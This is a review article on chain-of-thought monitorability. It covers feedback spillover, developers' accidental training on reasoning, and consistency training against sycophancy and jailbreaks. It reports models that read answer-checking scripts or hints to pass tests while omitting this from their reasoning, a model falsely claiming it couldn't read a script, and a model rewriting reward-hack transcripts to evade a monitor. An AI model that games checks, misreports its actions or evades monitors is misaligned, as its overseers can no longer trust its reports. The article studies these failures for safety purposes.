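An early research note, *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, introduced the term feedback spillover and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. In the most informative test, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones, then submit its answer to a checking script. The researchers had shifted the answer stored in the script by a random amount, so the correct answer always failed. The model could pass only by reading the stored answer or changing the script.

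GPT-4.1-mini was given only the short explanation that accompanied each command, not the command or the reasoning, and penalised any talk of reading the script. Early in training, the model's reasoning noted the stored answer. Later, it worked through the grid again without mentioning the script, and the judge found less talk of the script in both the reasoning and the output. In most runs, the model also read the script and claimed in its output, in the same turn, that it couldn't. It made no such claim in runs without the penalty.

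The penalty lowered the model's pass rate from 93.8% to 82.6%. In one run with four times as many training episodes, the pass rate reached 87% and the judge's score for the reasoning fell to 0.05, so longer training might reduce the drop in pass rate and strengthen the spillover.

The researchers also penalised the phrase "ground truth", the name of the variable that held the answer. The phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning, but the model typically wrote "answer" instead. A monitor can still learn what the model has read from a trace stating that the script expects the answer 22. Counting keywords therefore overstates how much information the reasoning lost in that test, and the judge's results are better evidence of obfuscation.

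In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, Drori and colleagues (2025) extended this work to larger models and other tasks. They also applied the test behind each output penalty to the reasoning, but only as a measurement, not in training. The last column of the table shows the results of combining two remedies, described below. All results are averages over ten runs.

| Task and model | What the penalty targeted in the output | Effect on the reasoning | With both remedies |
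|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with a checking script, Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier" or, in separate runs, any talk of reading the script | Fewer mentions of reading the script, though the model nearly always submitted the stored answer | No spillover, and the reward stayed high |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial, Qwen-14B | The derivative written out in full | The full derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
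| Questions with a hint that gives the answer, Qwen3-4B | Any mention of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | About as many mentions as without a penalty, but a reward close to zero |

The puzzle and the hinted questions are examples of obfuscation. The researchers randomised the correct answers, so a model that reliably gave them must have used the script or the hint, whatever it wrote in its reasoning.

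In the polynomial task, the output penalty targeted one way of writing out the calculation, but the model could instead use the product rule, which doesn't require the full derivative. The full derivative disappeared from the reasoning, perhaps because the model had stopped using it. One of the researchers conceded in reply to a reader that this is not obfuscation. The result still shows that a penalty on outputs can substantially change the reasoning that leads to them.

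Drori and colleagues conclude that output-based training "generally causes feedback spillover". That is a broad claim to base on three artificial tasks, two of which show obfuscation. They also say their results do not contradict the necessity argument, since the steps left out were ones the models did not need to write down. Harmful conduct that requires a long written plan may therefore remain visible under output supervision.

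The size of the effect probably depends on how clearly a model distinguishes its reasoning from its answer. A commenter on the earlier note pointed out that a small model may treat both as parts of one response, which would make spillover unsurprising. Larger models might separate them better, but size alone does not guarantee this, and developers can also train a model to reason in much the same style as it answers.

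In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitorability changed little over two large training runs. This suggests that spillover doesn't quickly make frontier models' reasoning useless for monitoring, but it doesn't rule out the loss of rarer disclosures, such as an occasional remark about a motive.

### Separating the reasoning from the output

Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each route. The first, called mind and face, uses one model (the mind) to write the reasoning and another (the face) to write the output. Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed this as "Shoggoth + Face". A habit that the face learns from the output penalty can't spread to the mind through shared weights, because the two models have none. But if the mind still receives the full reward, it can learn to write reasoning that leads the face to an acceptable output, so the conditional route stays open.

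The second remedy, reward targeting, removes the term R_out · ∇log π(z | x) from the update, so the output penalty directly adjusts only the output, while the task reward adjusts both the reasoning and the output. If a single model writes both, the penalty can still affect the reasoning through the shared weights. When both remedies are used, the mind (the model that writes the reasoning) is trained only on the task reward, and the face (the model that writes the output) is trained on the task reward and the penalty.

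The results on hinted questions show that the remedies can make training much harder. Each remedy on its own kept mentions of the hint in the reasoning but lowered the reward, and combining them brought the reward close to zero. The reward combines correct answers with the penalty for mentioning the hint, so a low reward can come from wrong answers, continued mentions of the hint in the output, or both.

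Running two models also takes more computing power, because the developer has to keep both sets of weights in memory and the face has to process the prompt and reasoning before it can continue from them. In the earlier note, training took 30% longer for the same number of episodes when the mind and face were the same size. The researchers had not optimised the system, and they put the upper limit at twice the usual computation. A smaller face would reduce the extra computation. Companies often already use a separate model to summarise raw reasoning for users, so this arrangement may be close to what they do now.

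Even so, separate models could learn to communicate in a private code, because the face has to interpret the mind's reasoning and both can adapt during joint training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes two ways to make this harder. Developers can freeze some of the models so that they can't learn new codes, or have a frozen model paraphrase the reasoning before the face reads it, which may destroy meaning hidden in the exact wording. But freezing models limits how much they can improve, and with enough training pressure, models may learn a code that survives paraphrasing.

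Reward targeting also requires the developer to know which part of the reward is the penalty. This is easy in an experiment that adds a separate penalty to the rest of the reward. A preference model, however, may give an answer one score for accuracy, tone and apparent honesty combined, so there is no separate penalty to remove. The developer could withhold the whole score from the reasoning, but the model would then lose feedback about which reasoning leads to good answers.

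### Transfer to tasks outside training

A narrow change in the reasoning would matter less if it affected only the tasks used in training. An experiment published in August 2026 tested whether the effect is that limited by comparing pressure on the reasoning with pressure on a summary written after it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with leaked information. They instructed the models to ignore this information but set a reward that favored using it.

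Four datasets contained different temptations:

- Exam questions came with leaked grader scores that favoured a wrong answer.
- Factual questions came after a statement of the user's belief, and agreeing with it earned the reward.
- Programming questions offered an incorrect function that happened to pass a leaked set of tests.
- Moral questions rewarded a corrupt choice that benefited the user.

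The researchers left out each of the four datasets in turn and trained on the other three, along with 800 ordinary exam questions. A language model penalised any disclosure of the reward hacking, either in the reasoning or in the summary. The researchers then tested the trained model on the missing dataset and on a fifth, in which a user expressed a false and dangerous medical belief. They report results from four random seeds.

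When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models hacked almost every time they could on the training tasks, and the CoT monitor flagged almost none of it. The same happened on the missing dataset and the medical questions. The models had learned to leave reward hacking out of their reasoning, even on subjects where they had never been penalized for disclosing it.

The pattern also appeared when the penalty applied only to the summary and not to the reasoning. In one medical example, the model chose the essential oils that the user believed in over the correct first aid for a burn. It had never seen a medical question of this kind, but its reasoning still did not disclose that it was following the user.

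Part of this transfer might have depended on the format, since the training questions put the leaked information between special tags. To test this, the researchers rewrote the test questions so that the leak appeared in ordinary prose, and transfer became weaker and less consistent. In the results they show for Qwen3-8B with pressure on the reasoning, the model still hid its hacking when the dataset left out of training was the programming questions or the leaked scores, but not when it was the factual questions. The results for the moral questions diverged.

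These findings show that the transfer can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in commercial training. Both models are small and from the same family. The questions are contrived, the hacks are easy to find, and the model needs no written reasoning to choose the favoured option. The main graphs also show the clearest examples from four runs, so the typical effect could be smaller. The penalty on summaries was stricter than the penalty on reasoning, so the experiment can't show which penalty would cause more obfuscation if both were equally strict.

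The reward scheme was also unusually one-sided. It rewarded the models for hacking and penalised them only for disclosing it, so honest work was never the better option. Output training usually also tries to reduce the misconduct itself. If it succeeds, some disclosures will be absent because there was no misconduct to disclose.

### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Keeping reasoning out of the reward is also harder than it sounds. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, the code included preference models, which could have rewarded reasoning for how it looked. The error occurred only in tasks using graphical computer interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected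 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems as well as before, so it was probably not using a hidden code there. But a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out, so the test can't detect a motive that the model never wrote down.

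Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports two earlier cases. A separate fault had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been visible to graders, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research argues that such errors show a development process too unreliable for more dangerous models. It estimates that someone could have found the larger fault in a few hours, for example by reading the exact input to the reward function in 100 random episodes. A fairly reliable process for preventing such faults, it estimates, would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood calls its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic wild speculation, but the sampling claim is easy to check. If 8%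 of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode. If only 0.01% are affected, the chance is about 1%, so rare errors need an automated check.

Redwood Research suggests a test in which the developer changes only the reasoning in a recorded run, scores the run again and checks whether the reward changes. If it does, the reasoning is reaching the grader. When the grader's scores vary from one reading to the next, the developer has to repeat the test to distinguish the effect from noise.

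Redwood Research does not regard the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's risk assessment did not rely much on monitoring the reasoning, so preserving it was not a top priority. Redwood also praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors.

Anthropic kept finding more sources of exposure. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August 2026 estimates of the share of episodes on which it trained after the reasoning had leaked into the reward calculation:

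| Model | Estimated share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%, but the two may measure different things, since the later estimate covers only leaked episodes that Anthropic went on to use for training. Zvi treats all the estimates as lower bounds. Anthropic wrote that it had previously believed almost all the sources were gone but then found others. The financial site Webull reports that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

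By August, Anthropic's view of the effect had also become less reassuring. According to Zvi's paraphrase, the company believes that the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, but sees no evidence that the reasoning became less faithful. The first conclusion is based on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Both can be true, because a test of whether the model acknowledges a hint, for instance, may not measure how well it conceals a side task.

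Mythos 5 is also on the list. Its reasoning persuaded a monitor that its attack was only part of a simulation, but its share of exposed episodes doesn't show that graders taught it to write such excuses. Testing this would require training a comparable model without the exposure.

### OpenAI's exposed reasoning

Redwood Research had contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which seemed not to have used its models' reasoning to determine rewards. OpenAI then built a system to automatically detect training on the chain of thought, scanned its earlier runs and found that some of its graders had also read the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account of the error and its conclusion that substantial damage was unlikely.

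The faulty grader scored 1.5% of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models. OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found that they agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. OpenAI's measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got a similar monitorability score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

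OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments to see how much grading it takes to change the reasoning. All but one of these experiments graded the reasoning in more samples than were accidentally graded during the training of any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Other properties may be more sensitive. For example, a model could keep explaining its calculations but stop mentioning a goal that the grader penalizes.

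Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case that the evidence could miss, in which the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected runs and the grader lowers the score only in those runs. The two kinds of grader would still agree almost all the time, and a general measure of monitorability might not change, yet the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal. Since 1.5% of runs were affected, this would involve about 15 runs in every million. (Redwood Research's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Frontier training is so large that even a tiny share of it may exceed the training used in most published experiments on obfuscation.

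In such a case, the model's reasoning might still reveal a harmful action that needed planning. But developers would lose evidence about the model's goals, which they could use to recognise a misaligned model before it acts. Redwood Research gives a tentative 3% probability that the training made the models suppress such concerning statements. Overall, it says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. That judgement depends partly on trusting OpenAI, which added important details after Redwood Research commented on a draft but did not publish all the relevant evidence.

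### Pressure that remains when graders cannot see the reasoning

A rule that graders must never receive the reasoning, backed by automated checks, would prevent these errors. It would not stop feedback spillover or keep a model from inheriting uninformative reasoning from its predecessors. Developers sometimes train new models on text written by earlier ones. If an earlier model learned to leave out its motives, its successor may learn to do the same without ever being penalized for disclosing them. Anthropic also disclosed that filters with access to the reasoning had selected some of Mythos Preview's training data from earlier models' transcripts. Such a filter can change what the new model learns to write even if no reward code receives the new model's reasoning.

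The developer's own decisions can also put pressure on the reasoning. Baker and colleagues accepted that fixing the problems a CoT monitor finds slightly favours the ones it misses. Schulz points out that choosing training methods by the monitor's results has the same effect.

An Anthropic experiment suggests how repeated feedback can weaken a monitor. The company asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacks to make them harder for a training monitor to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still detected every hack often enough for it to count as a severe issue. With up to ten rounds and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model brought about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because the company doesn't train against this monitor.

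To limit the pressure from its own decisions, Anthropic keeps its monitors and audits separate from the data it uses to correct a problem. When a monitor finds something, researchers build a small test that reproduces it, develop a correction against that test, and train on a third kind of data. They then check the result with the original monitors. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also added environments that penalised conduct such as gaining unauthorised privileges, after seeing such problems in early internal use. It developed these environments without repeatedly testing them against any evaluation or trying to recreate the settings where the problems had appeared. The environments gave no reward for completing the task, so the model gained nothing in them by secretly breaking the rules. In both cases, a warning can still influence training, but not as a score that the model is trained to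 improve.

None of this addresses the pressure that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers most important. He thinks Anthropic's models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, largely because of training, but he doubts that the accidental exposures are the main cause. He guesses that the models don't clearly distinguish their reasoning from their outputs and sometimes reason in the output, which graders are supposed to read. Training that improves the output would then also teach the model how its reasoning should look. If he is right, developers need to keep the reasoning and the output distinct during training, as well as hide the reasoning from the grader.

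He expects such pressure to affect mostly whether a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need to write down, rather than how well it can do difficult reasoning silently.

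## Training for consistent outputs

Consistency training can reduce an unwanted influence on a model without relying on its reasoning to disclose that influence.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. When GPT-3.5 answered a multiple-choice question about oil spills, it reasoned that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. When the prompt also contained a hint favouring option B, it argued that oil can break down and increase the nutrients. Either argument could pass as an honest attempt at the question, but comparing them shows that the hint changed the reasoning.

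Consistency training aims to make a model behave the same way on the clean prompt, which is the question alone, and the cued prompt, which adds the hint. It doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The main methods differ in what they match between the two prompts.

| What the training matches | Method | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| The whole response, word for word | Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | Nothing in the response |
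| The model's activations while it processes the prompt | Activation consistency training (ACT) | The wording of the response, at least directly |
| How often a chosen outcome occurs | Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) | Everything except that outcome |

### Matching the whole response

BCT, which Chua and colleagues introduced, has three steps:

1. The original model answers the clean prompt.
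2. The developer adds a hint that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give its earlier response to the cued prompt.

If y is the response to the clean prompt, the training minimises

L = −log π(y | x_cued),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to y after the cued prompt. The hint sometimes points to the correct option, because the aim is to make the answer independent of the hint, not opposed to it.

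Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities. Every cue used in training was an answer suggested by a user. They also trained a control model on its own answers to prompts without cues. For most cues, they measured how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. They also measured how often the model changed its answer when asked "Are you sure?" or when the options were reordered.

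| Cue | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The options appear in a different order | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT removed 86% of the trained cue's effect and 37% of the average effect of the untrained cues. The control model improved too, so about a third of the gain on untrained cues probably came from fine-tuning the model on its own answers. BCT barely reduced the effect of option order. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because option order adds no text for the model to learn to ignore, and nobody can write a clean prompt whose options have no order. BCT also didn't make answers more stable when the researchers rephrased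 the questions.

BCT reduced the kind of bias that is hardest for a monitor to catch, which is biased reasoning that is internally consistent and supports the final answer. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the share of GPT-3.5's responses containing such reasoning fell from 27.2% to 15.1% after BCT.

Chua and colleagues regard this as an improvement in faithfulness, because the cue no longer influences the answer and the reasoning therefore no longer leaves out an influence. Hase and Potts's counterfactual simulation training instead left the influence in place and taught the model to disclose it. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 cue-following responses by hand and found mentions of only two kinds of cue. For suggested answers, the original model mentioned the cue in 4% of cases and the BCT model in none. Because GPT-3.5 almost never disclosed its cues even before BCT, the experiment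 couldn't show what BCT would do to a model that often does.

### Matching the activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, October 2025) applied BCT to newer models and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. The clean prompt was the direct harmful request, and the cued prompt was the same request inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play. BCT taught the model to respond to the jailbreak with the refusal it had given to the direct request.

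They compared this with ACT, their own method, which trains the model's internal state instead of its words. Its loss is the average over layers l and token positions t of

‖h_l,t(x_cued) − h⁰_l,t(x_clean)‖²,

where h is the activation in the model being trained and h⁰ the activation in the original model. The positions are those at the end of the prompt where the two versions have the same text. In a preliminary test, the researchers copied the clean prompt's activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the cued prompt. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. ACT tries to build that effect into the weights.

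The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest model they tested, were:

| Measure | Original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy on MMLU without suggestions | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, ClearHarm test set | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
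| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

The original Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so neither method could improve it much. On Gemma 3 27B, resistance rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT. BCT worked much better than ACT against jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that merely look dangerous. Every jailbreak example in the training data taught a refusal, and the researchers expect that adding examples of harmless requests would correct the unnecessary refusals. They conclude that ACT had virtually no effect on harmless requests, although Gemini's score on XSTest fell by eight points, which could be chance because that set has only 86 requests.

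BCT has a practical advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on model answers because its target responses come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues instead used old GPT-3.5 answers to train Gemini to resist suggestions, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%. The advantage depends on the original model behaving well on the clean prompt. They kept jailbreak examples only where the model had refused the direct request, since BCT would otherwise have taught it to be consistently unsafe.

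### When the matched response includes reasoning

BCT trains every part of the response it copies, so it trains the reasoning only if the developer generates that response with reasoning included. Half the examples in the 2024 study contained step-by-step reasoning. Google DeepMind ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off, so those responses had no separate reasoning to match. The results therefore don't show how BCT would affect Gemini's chain of thought, although feedback spillover could still change it.

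The clean prompt doesn't contain the hint, so a response to it can't mention the hint. If that response includes reasoning, BCT directly trains the model to write reasoning that leaves the hint out. The model can lower its loss by ignoring the hint, no longer writing about it, or both.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trained models with their reasoning switched on. In one example, they asked Qwen3-8B after BCT how inflation affects savings, and added "THE ANSWER IS C" to the prompt. The model's reasoning defended C, that inflation forces households to save more, without mentioning the hint. A single example can't show that BCT caused the omission, but this kind of result is a concern for monitoring because the hint still sways the answer while the reasoning looks independent.

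Their own method changes who writes the training text. The model in training responds to the cued prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token of that response as if it had followed the clean prompt. Training reduces the difference

δ_t = log π(y_t | earlier tokens, x_cued) − log π₀(y_t | earlier tokens, x_clean),

where π₀ is the frozen copy. Averaged across three model families, the models gave the user's wrong answer in 15.4% of cases before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after the new method. It also largely avoided some losses of ability under BCT, including a 28-point drop on a mathematics benchmark.

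This method probably also discourages the model from disclosing the hint. For example, the model in training might give a word that refers to the hint a probability of 0.3, while the frozen copy, whose prompt has no hint, gives it 0.001. The difference δ would then be about 5.7, so training would push strongly against that word. The study's measures of sycophancy count only final answers, so they would not detect a drop in disclosure.

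### Matching only the rate of an outcome

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, designed RMCT to avoid this pressure. It uses reinforcement learning and compares how often an outcome occurs, without comparing the text of any two responses:

1. The model writes many responses to each prompt, 128 in the main experiments.
2. A classifier T gives each response a 1 if it has the outcome, such as choosing the hinted option, and a 0 if it doesn't.
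3. The share of 1s gives a rate for each prompt. Here p is the rate on the cued prompt, and p_ref is the reference rate, which comes from the clean prompt.
4. Each response to the cued prompt earns a reward according to whether it moves p towards p_ref.

The reward for response i is

r_i = −(p − p_ref)(T_i − p).

Suppose the model chooses the hinted option in 70% of responses to the cued prompt and 40% of responses to the clean one. A response that follows the hint gets a reward of −(0.7 − 0.4)(1 − 0.7) = −0.09, and one that doesn't gets −(0.7 − 0.4)(0 − 0.7) = +0.21, so training makes hint-following less common. The average reward is zero, since 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0. If the cued rate were below 40%, both signs would reverse and training would raise that rate, and if it were exactly 40%, every reward would be zero.

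The formula comes from minimising half the squared gap, ½(p − p_ref)². Its gradient is (p − p_ref) times the gradient of p, so the correction grows with the gap. Estimating p from a sample of responses adds a small error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

RMCT does not directly reward or penalise disclosure, because every response that follows the hint earns −0.09 whether or not it mentions the hint. It can still discourage disclosure through conditional spillover. Suppose half of the responses mention the hint, and 90% of those follow it, compared with 50% of the rest. The overall rate is still 70%, but responses that mention the hint earn −0.06 on average and the others earn +0.06. Training will then favour reasoning that leaves the hint out. Imran and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend defining the outcome only by the model's final action, not its reasoning.

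RMCT can also work without a clean prompt. The reference rate can instead be the average or the minimum across several versions of an input, which would suit cues that nobody can remove, such as the order of the options. The researchers have only tested RMCT with a single clean prompt as the reference.

### Does the model still disclose the cue?

Imran and colleagues compared BCT and RMCT on Llama 3.1 8B, which was instructed to reason step by step, and on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. They trained both models on questions that came with an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested them with this cue and five others on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. They checked whether each cue changed the answer and, when the answer switched to the cued option, whether the response mentioned the cue.

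| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Following the trained cue | Both methods reduced it, BCT more | Both methods reduced it, BCT more |
| Following the other cues, on average | Both methods reduced it about equally | RMCT reduced it; BCT had no significant effect |
| Mentioning the trained cue | Large fall with BCT; no significant fall with RMCT | Large fall with BCT; a significant fall with RMCT |
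| Mentioning the other cues, on average | Large fall with BCT; no significant fall with RMCT | Large fall with BCT; a rise with RMCT |

BCT failed on the other cues for GPT-OSS-20B mainly because it made the model more susceptible to one of them. With that cue, the conversation already contained a wrong answer attributed to the model, and the user asked the model to explain its reasoning.

A control version of BCT that used only clean prompts left mentions close to their original rate, so the fall in mentions came from matching cued and clean responses. BCT also reduced mentions of cues that were absent from its training, just as the penalties on reasoning and summaries described earlier led to omissions in new cases.

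Part of the fall could be an artefact, though. The researchers took only one response to each version of a question, and on questions this hard, a model's answer often changes by chance. As training weakens the cue, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining switches, which involve no influence to disclose. In a hypothetical example, the cue causes 30 switches before training and chance causes 10. If the model mentions the cue in 80% of the switches the cue caused and in none of the others, the measured rate is 60%. After training, the cue causes five switches and chance still causes 10, so the measured rate drops to 27%, even though the model still mentions the cue in 80% of the switches the cue caused.

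This could explain part of BCT's effect on the trained cue and part of RMCT's one significant fall. It can't easily explain the results for the other cues on Llama, where both methods reduced cue-following about equally but only BCT significantly reduced mentions. The definition of a mention was also broad, covering any text that would make no sense without the cue. A monitor that doesn't already know the cue would recognise fewer of these mentions, so the figures overstate how much either model discloses in practice.

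RMCT needs far fewer questions than BCT but much more computation. BCT used 2,048 cued examples and 2,048 ordinary instructions, and earlier tests suggested that it needed at least 2,000 cued examples to have a significant effect. RMCT used 64 questions, with two prompts per question and 128 responses per prompt, for a total of 16,384 responses. That is four times as many training examples as BCT used, and it took roughly four times the computation.

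### What the model learns about the cue

Removing a hint's influence isn't always desirable, since users are sometimes right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, RMCT and AttCT, which matches the model's attention patterns. They used the same questions for all four methods and recorded their predictions in advance. The models answered with a single letter, so the study tests how a cue affects their answers but not whether they disclose it.

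All four methods reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. On questions that a model got wrong without a hint, the original models followed either kind of hint more than half the time, and the trained models followed both far less often. This follows from the objective, because ignoring the hint altogether always minimises the loss. The researchers tried to make BCT more selective by using targets that depended on whether the hint was correct, but this mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds of hint.

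The position of the hint also mattered. In training, it always came before the question. Among hints that the original Llama followed at similar rates, ACT reduced the following of wrong hints by 82% when the hint came before the answer options and by 17% when it came after them. RMCT on Llama depended least on position. RMCT's strong results on Gemma were partly misleading, because the trained model answered D on 54% of questions without a hint, and a model that usually answers D will seem to resist any hint that points to another letter.

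The training also left in place the pathway that carries hints to the answer. The researchers had previously found that a few attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words, carry most of the hint's influence. When they reset those heads to their state on the prompt without the hint, 60–91% of the remaining hint-caused errors disappeared. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The models had learned to give less weight to familiar hints, so a developer can't assume that they will resist new kinds.

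### Extensions to other threats

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency training on four problems besides sycophancy and ordinary jailbreaks. BCT helped with all four, while the methods that match internal states often failed.

| Problem | BCT | Methods that match internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless biographical facts add up until the model adopts a persona, such as a dictator's | Reduced adoption to near zero, including for personas not used in training | One method also stopped it, but the model could no longer discuss biographical details constructively |
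| An attacker writes the start of the model's reply | Stopped the attack | No meaningful improvement |
| After repeated rejections, the model writes text resembling distress and may choose to delete itself | Eliminated the pattern | Slightly worse than no training |
| Misconduct returns when a particular training prompt reappears | Reduced it to near zero | No results reported |

These methods fail on attacker-written replies because they compare activations only on the prompt. The attacker's text comes after the prompt, so those activations are the same with or without the attack. BCT trains the model on the text that follows the attack, where the attack has its effect.

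The last problem arises from inoculation prompting, a way to limit the damage from bad behaviour in training data. During training, the developer adds a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the prompt and behaves normally without it. *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* reports that the models were almost never misaligned without the prompt, but misbehaved again when the researchers restored it. BCT can train the model to give its normal responses even when the prompt is present. Gautam and colleagues report that this also protected against paraphrases of the prompt.

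Training against one problem can make another worse. BCT on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy, but BCT on frustration made the model worse at refusing jailbreaks. A model should stay calm and keep helping when its answers are repeatedly rejected, but it shouldn't respond that way to a dangerous request. These comparisons use the researchers' strongest results, so they show that transfer can help or harm, but not how often it does either.

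In some cases, the two responses ought to differ slightly. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, work from Meta, used pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. Matching whole responses would penalise harmless differences such as "he" and "she", so they match the average quality score that a reward model gives to the responses. Apart from how they estimate the averages, the correction to each response's reward is

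−α(r̄ − r̄′)(r_i − r̄),

where r_i is the response's score, r̄ and r̄′ are the average scores for the two prompts, and α sets the strength. This has the same form as the RMCT reward, with a score in place of a yes-or-no outcome, but it moves both prompts towards each other instead of moving one towards a reference.

The reward model can itself be biased, and may score the same answer differently depending on the person in the prompt. One version of the method swaps the demographic words in a response and scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, so that this bias isn't mistaken for a difference between the answers. Demir and colleagues report smaller differences between groups without a loss of overall quality. But equal average scores don't guarantee equal advice, because two different recommendations can earn the same score.

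They also labelled about 2,500 pairs according to whether race or gender should affect the answer, and trained the model to be consistent only on the pairs where it shouldn't. The labels keep the model from learning to ignore a patient's sex when it is medically relevant, but someone has to decide in advance which differences are irrelevant.

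## What consistency can show when the reasoning cannot be read

Whether a prompt looks like a test is another difference that should not affect a model's conduct. Researchers can measure its effect by comparing a model's outputs on test-like and deployment-like prompts, without reading any reasoning. This is most useful in three situations:

- The developer withholds the reasoning. Outsiders often see only a summary of it, or nothing. When OpenAI compared its models' monitorability with that of other companies' models, it used three that give access to the full chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking.
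- The model writes no reasoning or very little, as in GPT-6 Astra's empty and nearly empty traces.
- The reasoning exists, but a monitor can't rely on it. Training may have taught the model to leave things out, or the reasoning and the action may disagree. Anwar and colleagues cite transcripts in which a model reasons that it must escalate a problem, then simply continues the task.

Reasoning can also become less informative without looking any different. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's tests of two successive Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5%, while the rate of spontaneous remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only the remarks would conclude that the newer model was less aware of tests. But the question may have prompted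 the recognition, so the higher figure doesn't show what Opus 4.6 noticed while working.

### Reasoning in the visible answer

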